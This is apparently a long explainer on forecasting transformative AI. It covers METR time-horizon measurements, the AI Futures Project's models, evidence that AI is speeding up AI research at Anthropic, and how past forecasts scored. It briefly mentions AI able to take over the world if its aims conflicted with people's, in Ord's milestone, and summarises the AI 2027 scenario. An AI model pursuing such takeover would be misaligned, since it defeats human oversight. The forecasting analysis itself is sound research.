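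His other reply is to compare AI with reference classes, such as other ambitious technologies that a field of research set out to build. If such efforts often succeed within a century, an f of 1/10,000 is too pessimistic. This comparison narrows the choice of f, although people can disagree about which technologies are comparable, and historians are more likely to remember the efforts that succeeded.

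The method also doesn't account for how close AI has come to being transformative. An AI that writes most of a company's software and one that can't finish a sentence both count as failures, and a further year without TAI lowers the estimated chance per trial by the same amount in either case. Forecasters in 1956 had little other evidence to use. A forecaster today can use the result as a starting point, but has to raise it to account for AI's progress since then.

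## Models based on trends in AI capability

Some forecasters measure what AI can do, estimate how fast it is improving, and extend the trend to the point at which AI would be transformative. The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes to do the task.

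### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's suite had about 230 tasks in early 2026, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. If a task has no successful times, a researcher estimates its length.

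Each model attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Models fail more often as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to each model's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

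For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and β works out to about 0.6. The curve predicts an 82% chance of success on a one-hour task and 56% on an eight-hour task. The model's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes. The curve predicts a 17% chance of success on a 167-hour task, which is a full working month, but METR had no tasks longer than 30 hours to check this against.

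A 12-hour horizon means that a model succeeds about half the time on tasks that take people 12 hours, though the model usually finishes much faster than people do. That rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

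### How fast the horizon grows

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

(METR published the first five values in January 2026, before it corrected an error in its method.)

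The estimated doubling time is shorter for more recent periods. In the January release, METR (2026) estimates it at 196 days for 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024.

Some of this acceleration comes from a change of tasks. In January, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the two sets of models were mostly the same. The new suite lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In a METR note on the metric's limitations (2026), one of its main authors relays a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that if METR has consistently misjudged how long these tasks take, it may also have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

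In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The procedure had penalized steep curves, which made all the curves too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered recent values by up to 20%, and other reasonable choices would lower them further. The horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 12 hours to about 7 if METR leaves out the tasks it has made public, and to about 7 hours 40 minutes under one adjustment for errors in the human completion times.

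If these errors make a horizon wrong by a factor of two, they shift a forecast by only one doubling, or a few months of progress. The rate of growth matters more. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, less than a year apart, the horizon grew twelvefold, which is 3.6 doublings of about 3.2 months each. Using 7 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of 12 lengthens each doubling to about four months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

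Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons without assuming that it does. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes. The 89-day fit therefore includes progress through this easier range and probably overstates the underlying rate. But the rise from 1 hour to 12 was above that range, so a doubling time of about four months still looks reasonable for the past two years.

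*How to game the METR plot* objects that only 14 tasks fell in the range from one to four hours, which the best models of 2025 had reached. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One of METR's authors, replying to similar criticism in *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said that the team had built the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. That was enough to measure growth from seconds to hours, but it leaves few tasks for distinguishing between strong models.

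By May 2026 the suite had become too easy. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new assessment in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the assessment includes longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse when a task required judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

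### From a trend to a probability

Increasing the time horizon from 16 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/16) = 3.4 doublings. That would take about 14 months if the horizon doubles every four months, or 24 months if it doubles every seven. Counting from May 2026, the month-long horizon would arrive in mid-2027 or spring 2028. In its original paper, METR expected it in 2030, based on the slower trend and the weaker models of early 2025.

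A month-long horizon at 50% success is an arbitrary place to stop, however. A company that wants to hand over whole projects may need a model that succeeds at least 80% of the time, and may need it to handle work that takes a person a year. Starting from Opus 4.6's 80% horizon of 1.2 hours in February 2026, the dates are:

| 80% horizon needed | Doublings | At 3 months each | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
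|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 7.1 | late 2027 | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
| One year | 10.7 | late 2028 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| Three years | 12.3 | early 2029 | early 2030 | early 2033 |

To get a probability, a forecaster has to weight the rows and columns. Suppose she considers the three requirements equally likely, and gives the growth rates weights of 25%, 50% and 25%. The weights of the cells that fall before the end of 2028 then add up to 33%, and those before the end of 2030 add up to 83%.

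These are probabilities that AI will do long software tasks reliably, not that TAI will exist. If she thinks the chance of TAI by the end of 2030 is 40% with such an AI and 2% without it, then p = 0.83 × 0.4 + 0.17 × 0.02 = 34%. In the running example, P(D) is about 23%. Changing the 40% to 20% or 70% would change p to 17% or 59%, and measuring time horizons cannot settle which estimate is right.

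Some evidence on the link comes from other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to areas including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. If both software and screen-based horizons keep doubling every four months, screen-based work will stay about two years behind software. If they double every seven months, the lag will be three to four years. Physical work may take longer still, because Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee was about two minutes.

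Unlike most jobs, the tasks also come with full instructions and a clear test of success. The people METR times are new to the problem, and an experienced employee would finish much sooner. Few month-long projects are self-contained, because people doing them talk to colleagues and change their plans. A model could therefore reach a horizon of a month on METR's tasks and still be unable to replace an employee for a month.

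### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses these trends to estimate a probability distribution for when AI will reach certain milestones. The first is the automated coder, which the group considers to have arrived when the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

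The model was first built around time horizons. It starts with an assumed horizon that an automated coder would need, and uses METR's data to estimate how much effective compute an AI system requires to reach it. It then projects the growth of effective compute, including a feedback loop. Better AI speeds up research on algorithms, so effective compute grows faster and the next improvement comes sooner. Once an automated coder exists, progress depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments worth running.

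Nobody knows the right value for most of these inputs, so the model uses a probability distribution for each. Each run draws a value for every input, simulates the future with those values, and records when each milestone arrives. After many runs, the model's F(t) for a milestone is the share of runs in which it has arrived by year t. If an automated coder arrives by the end of 2028 in 400 of 1,000 runs, the model's probability that one exists by then is 40%.

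In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their timelines in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030. Both had lowered their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone makes his date about six months earlier.

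Even so, a one-year horizon at a steady four months per doubling would not arrive until late 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The model gives an earlier date because it allows superexponential growth, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the 10.7 doublings take 27 months instead of 43, and the date is May 2028. If each later doubling takes 10% more time, they take 71 months, and the date is early 2032.

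The argument for superexponential growth is that an AI as capable as a person at everything would have no upper limit on its time horizon, so the horizon must eventually grow faster than exponentially. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't establish when the speed-up begins. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which would have reflected such a speed-up. In its note on the metric's limitations, METR adds that the one parameter controlling the speed-up in the AI Futures model can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

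Growth could also slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January data, attributes the recent speed partly to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Companies could multiply their spending on this quickly while it was a small part of their budgets. The commentary forecasts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this spending is a sizeable share, but it still gives a median of three years to AGI.

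In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded much of the criticism of their model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does. It adds two other ways to estimate the effective compute required, from AI companies' revenue and from coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

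They prefer uplift, and extrapolate its excess over 1, since an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI today, the excess is 0.5. If that doubles every six months, uplift reaches 2 after six months, 3 after a year and 9 after two years. Uplift is closer than success on a test to the event the model is meant to forecast, but it is much harder to measure. Switching to uplift hardly changed the forecasts.

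### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The feedback loop was largely hypothetical when the project built its model. The best evidence that it has started comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff.

METR tracked an Anthropic index that combines scores on many tests, and included three strong models the company had not released. The index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, which is 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that this ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR's overall range for the ratio is 1.3 to 3.

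The unreleased models matter to this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone are also consistent with a single jump from Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the current acceleration. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR thinks that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. If so, AI has raised the pace of progress to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times its earlier level.

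Outsiders can't check this guess properly. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR says the redactions removed most of the evidence it had found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 1.7 therefore rests on the judgement of well-placed observers and could be far off. The same calculation gives 1.2 and 2.6 for the ends of METR's overall range.

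Anthropic's employees report much larger effects. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's most capable internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier. However, when METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it concluded that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions, and earlier METR research finding that people judge AI's effects on productivity badly.

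Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, Anthropic's AI wouldn't improve 12 times as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, examined what Anthropic's reported growth in code implies about the speed of its research. A reader's comment on his analysis explains the main difficulty. If AI can't accelerate half of the work, making the other half instantaneous only doubles the total speed. Making that other half 12 times as fast gives a total speed-up of 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or 1.85. This happens to be close to METR's estimate, although nobody knows whether the true share is half.

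The feedback loop sustains itself only if each improvement in AI speeds up research by a larger factor than the work needed for the next improvement grows. Suppose research becomes 1.7 times as fast, but the next equal gain takes twice as much research. That gain would take about 1.18 times as long as the last one (2/1.7), and progress would slow unless the company added more people or chips. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of this point. For now, most of the speedup comes from people using AI as an assistant, though METR sees signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part.

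OpenAI's figures, also self-reported, are less dramatic. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam examines data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI can complete are far shorter than METR's horizons suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam thinks that automatically marked tests favour clear-cut problems, and that the gap between tests and real work is widening.

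METR agrees with the first half of this, and had already warned that models do worse on messy tasks and perform much worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check does. But data from real work have a selection problem too, because staff may give better models harder assignments of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. Naam also has little comparable data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. OpenAI itself says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028.

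### The November 2026 forecast

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) again moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The main milestone they forecast is now the superhuman AI researcher, which arrives when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. In November all of them thought it likely to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development much.

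| Method | Date for the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how far it has automated its research | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's runs that match an AI speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

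The dates agree well, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company. If Anthropic's ratings of its own research are too generous, or its index overstates the recent gains, several of the dates will be too early.

The last row also has the weakness of treating METR's estimate as certain, because it keeps only the runs that match it. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, less than 4% of runs had a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026, so this discards at least 96% of them. A forecaster who trusted the model before METR's report should have allowed for the chance that METR was wrong. Suppose she had given a real speed-up of this size a 4% chance, and thought METR would report one 80% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it didn't. After the report, her probability should be 0.032/(0.032 + 0.096), or 25%. With a false-report rate of 1% instead of 10%, it should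 be 77%.

The alternative is that the model was wrong, as its authors accept. They have looked for the error but reached no strong conclusion, so the surviving runs may match the current speed-up for the wrong reasons and be a poor guide to 2027. Independent testing might catch this kind of problem, and Sarma and colleagues recommend it for all influential timeline models.

Others who accept METR's findings draw a weaker conclusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks many people are reacting so strongly to the report because they ignored earlier signs.

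The forecast in the update most relevant to p is for a later milestone, an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks and can automate all white-collar work. The update gives this a 35–65% chance of happening before 2028. In spring 2026, LEAP's experts had given only about a 20% chance to their own, less demanding version of AGI by 2039. They answered before METR's report, but the report would have to be extremely strong evidence to close a gap that large.

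In the running example, a 35% probability that transformative AI exists gives a P(D) of 24%, and a 65% probability gives 36%. Both values of P(D) are too high for a forecast of job losses by the end of 2027, because an AI that arrives in October 2027 would have only three months to change the labour market.

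## How earlier forecasts have turned out

LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project disagree widely, and neither has a track record on TAI itself. No forecast of its arrival has come true, and most of the dates people have given are still in the future. The few that have passed provide little evidence about who forecasts well. The median respondent in Müller and Bostrom's survey gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022. It didn't arrive, but events that a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance fail to happen nine times out of ten.

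Older forecasts of AI timelines have a discouraging record. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, cited by Sarma and colleagues, analyzed 95 predictions and couldn't tell the experts' forecasts from those of non-experts, or from earlier forecasts that had already failed. Most such predictions were informal and had vague targets. Proper scoring requires nearer and clearer questions, such as how well AI will do on a benchmark, how long a task it can finish, or how much money it will earn.

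### Eighteen months of progress

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reviewed a set of earlier forecasts of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own answers with those of other experts, superforecasters and the public. He checks each forecast against the latest result and notes whether his own confidence interval contained it.

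| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
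| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd had expected more progress on the two benchmarks than most other panelists, so their errors were larger than his. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

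Todd blames two mistakes for his own misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also thought of progress as adding percentage points to low scores rather than multiplying them. The same rate of progress that doubles a score from 2% to 4% would raise a score of 10% to about 20%, not 12%.

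The timing of Todd's check favours his conclusion. He published in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. A forecast for December can prove too low as soon as AI passes it, but nobody can show that it was too high until December is over. His own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue may still prove too high. The timing can't explain the misses on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, where AI passed his figures a year early. But the same models produced both results, so the two misses are not independent tests of his judgement.

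### One question in detail

The largest surprise was in mathematics. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts about the Millennium Prize Problems, famous unsolved problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Tetlock and Karger, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. AI researchers who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 were even more pessimistic. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054.

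In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd warns that formal validation could take several years. That autumn, Alpöge and Claude reported a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is on the same list. If either proof holds up, the event happened about a year after the panel's forecast.

The LEAP panel did quite well by the usual scoring rule. It gave 60% to something that happened, for a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. But a 60% chance over 15 years, spread evenly, is only about 6% in the first year, and the panel probably thought the first year less likely than later ones, which would make the figure even lower. So a forecast with a distant deadline can score well and still be badly wrong about timing, which a disruption forecast needs to get right. Todd himself had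 given 7% by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who got it right. Gary Marcus called his prediction of July 2025 "pure fantasy".

### Forecasters who expected faster progress

Some forecasters did not underestimate the pace of AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through the AI Digest project's newsletter and social media, made forecasts for the end of 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030.

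| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
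| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

This group was almost exactly right about FrontierMath. Todd forecast a lower number, even though he made his forecast months later and for a date a year further off. But even this group's revenue forecasts were far too low, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Most of those who explained their reasoning also expected revenue only to double or triple, and it grew 4.8-fold.

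The AI Futures Project erred in the other direction. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over all programming in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the pace of real events with the scenario for each measurable prediction, and estimates that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

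The project's predictions varied a great deal in accuracy. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025 but reached only 74.5%. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the project's model, but 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph it originally published, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on how the predictions are weighted. Weighting all 15 equally gives 75%, but seven of them concern compute, so the project averages by category instead.

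The scenario's year of explosive progress begins 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this period would begin after 32 months and end after 51, running from late 2027 to mid-2029. After also allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, the project estimated mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Those dates soon looked too late. Todd, citing the project's August 2026 update, puts the pace at 70–90%. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR is right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. That is only one measure, and it depends on METR's guess about AI's share of the acceleration. Still, anyone who had treated the 65% figure as fixed would have been misled within the year.

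The overall forecast could still be right despite the slow start. Todd notes that *AI 2027* described the path its authors thought most likely, and that their median was later. When a distribution has a long tail of late dates, the most likely date comes before the median, so events should usually lag behind such a scenario even if the forecaster's distribution is exactly right.

### Company leaders and the slow economy

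Company leaders have a worse reputation than Todd's scoring suggests. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions by September and marked four of them as missed:

- Elon Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
- Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.
- Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in 2025.
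- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that AI would outperform radiologists within five years.

This is weak evidence because the site picks the most attention-grabbing claims, five is a very small sample, and two AI models check the verdicts. The site also graded Hinton by the number of radiologists, which grew by 17% between 2014 and 2023, although he predicted that AI would read scans better than they do. *2025 in AI predictions* judges Amodei less harshly, concluding that he was probably wrong but that the true share of code written by AI may have been high.

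The forecast from these companies that comes closest to TAI is still unresolved. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government to expect systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines this prediction sceptically. Nobody has tested Todd's rule for six-month promises on two-year ones, but if it held for them, these systems would arrive between early 2027 and about the end of 2030.

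In a podcast quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman Admits Getting AI's Timeline Wrong*, Altman says he expected much more disruption soon after GPT-4, and he blames his mistake on the economy's inertia. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, but those who predicted a transformed world have so far been wrong. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none.

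A disruption forecast has to account for both errors. Suppose the forecaster in the running example decides that people have underestimated AI's progress, and raises p from 0.3 to 0.4. She also decides that they have overestimated how quickly society reacts, and lowers P(D | TAI) from 0.5 to 0.4. Her new forecast is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.22, the same as before. With only the first correction, it would have risen to 0.26. The revenue figures are a reason not to make the second correction too large, since customers have adopted AI much faster than even enthusiasts expected.

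### When the revisions all point the same way

AI researchers, Cotra and the superforecasters have all moved their dates earlier since 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute found that LEAP's experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact in the nine months to spring 2026. These changes alone are not enough reason to assume that the next revision will also be towards earlier dates, or to move a forecast earlier now in anticipation.

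A coherent forecaster can't think this about her own probability. Suppose she gives TAI a 30% chance by 2040 and is waiting for an important study. She thinks there is a 25% chance that its results will raise her estimate to 60%, and a 75% chance that they will lower it to 20%. The average, 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20%, is 30%. In general:

p today = Σ P(e) × P(TAI | e)

where the sum runs over every result e that she might see. If the average came to 40%, she would already have reason to believe 40%, and should say so today. She may still think a downward revision more likely than an upward one, as in this example, provided that the upward one would be larger.

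The rule applies to the probability that TAI exists by a fixed year, not to the median date. The steady forecaster from the beginning knows in advance that her median will always be 14 years ahead, so it moves a year later with each year that passes without TAI. Her probability for 2040 also falls, from 50% to 47.5% after the first such year, but this balances the small chance that TAI arrives that year and the probability jumps to 100%. Median dates should therefore drift later when nothing surprising happens, but in recent forecasts they have moved earlier.

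A coherent forecaster who starts at 10% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%. The event must happen in half of the cases where she reaches 50%, so a higher chance of reaching it would put her starting probability above 10%. In general, the chance of ever rising from one probability to a higher one is at most the old probability divided by the new one. Between the 2022 tournament and LEAP's 2026 survey, the superforecasters' probability of AGI by about mid-century rose from 20.5% to about 40%. Ignoring the differences in definition, the limit for that rise is 0.205/0.4, or about 51%, so rational forecasters could easily have made the revision after some surprising news.

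The case is not much stronger when several groups change their forecasts in the same direction, because they all saw ChatGPT and the models that followed it. Sarma and colleagues argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the evidence, but they also point out that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can produce shared errors.

There is some direct evidence that forecasters react too slowly. Todd tended to forecast midway between an old trend and a new one, and Mowshowitz criticised late reactions to METR's report. This would justify a correction, but its size depends on how much of the warranted change forecasters usually make, which nobody has measured. Suppose a panel has just moved from 20% to 30%. If panels usually move only half as far as the evidence warrants, the right figure is 40%. If they move two-thirds as far, it is 35%. If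 they have learned from their mistakes, it is 30%, and Todd says that his own forecasts improved after he corrected his errors at the end of 2025.

Extrapolating from revisions to a forecast can give absurd results. Between June and late October 2026, the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved 27 months earlier, to November 2030. If the median kept moving at that rate, it would equal the current date by mid-2027, which is earlier than the site's median date for *weakly* general AI.

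Forecasts can also change direction. Sarma and colleagues, writing in early 2026, put the Metaculus forecasts at about five years from 2025, or roughly 2030, even for questions that require robotics. The general AI date therefore seems to have moved later by June, then earlier again. Kokotajlo's dates also moved later, from about 2027 to about 2030 in late 2025, and then earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in their April update, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Anyone who had corrected Kokotajlo's estimate for its recent trend at the end of 2025 would have made it later, just before the evidence pointed to an earlier date.

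### From benchmarks to transformative AI

People who forecast benchmarks well may have noticed something that also matters for TAI, such as that the faster trend since 2024 was continuing. Mathematics offers some support for this. Todd had expected a gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. The gap turned out to be small, and the forecasters who had been right about the benchmark had the better guide to what followed.

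The AI Impacts surveys are less encouraging. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 survey and judged the researchers' forecasts "just right" overall. Despite this good record on milestones, researchers have since moved their date for HLMI almost two decades earlier.

Transformative AI is hard to forecast partly because the dates in question are so far away. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and her colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. That is an impressive advantage of eight months, but the end of 2040 is about 5,100 days away.

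A second difficulty is that two people can agree about every benchmark and still disagree about TAI. In the AI Digest survey, those who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later, but were no more accurate. They did slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. They disagree mainly about how well benchmarks measure progress towards AGI. If one of them gives TAI a 40% chance by 2030 and the other 5%, and both correctly predict next year's scores, their records are no reason to prefer either number.

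AI systems may let researchers measure how quickly forecasting skill fades over longer horizons. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, argues that the next task is to learn how such success declines on less conventional questions. Unlike a person, an AI forecaster can start again with only the information available at some past date, so researchers could ask it about events one, five and fifteen years after that date and compare the results. However, a language model may have been trained on accounts of what happened, and it is harder to find a capable model that hasn't been when the starting date is further back.

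## Turning several estimates into one number

No source of timelines has a record good enough to rule out the others, so most forecasters will want to use several. To get from a pile of published estimates to a single p, they have to do five things in order:

1. Restate each estimate so that it concerns the same event.
2. Find its value for the same year.
3. Remove the probability it gave to years that have already passed.
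4. Decide how much weight each source deserves.
5. Pool the results.

People argue most about the last step, but the other four often change the answer more.

### Matching the event and the year

LEAP's experts gave their version of AGI about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. To turn this into a probability for TAI, a forecaster has to estimate how likely TAI is by 2039 if that milestone is reached by then, and how likely it is if not. If she estimates 90% and 15%, her probability of TAI by 2039 is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 30%. The 15% allows for AI that transforms the world without beating top professionals in every office job.

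Some forecasters avoid this conversion by defining their target in terms of what matters to them. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when AI will be doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress and able to take over the world if its aims conflicted with people's. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that people would disagree for years about whether AI could take over. Ord replied that even with a measurable milestone, such as AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs, somebody still has to estimate how the milestone relates to the date that matters. He added that the forecast may depend on a last 1% of jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons. This is a fair point, but estimates for a measurable milestone are easier to pool, because another forecaster can reject the conversion and keep the estimate.

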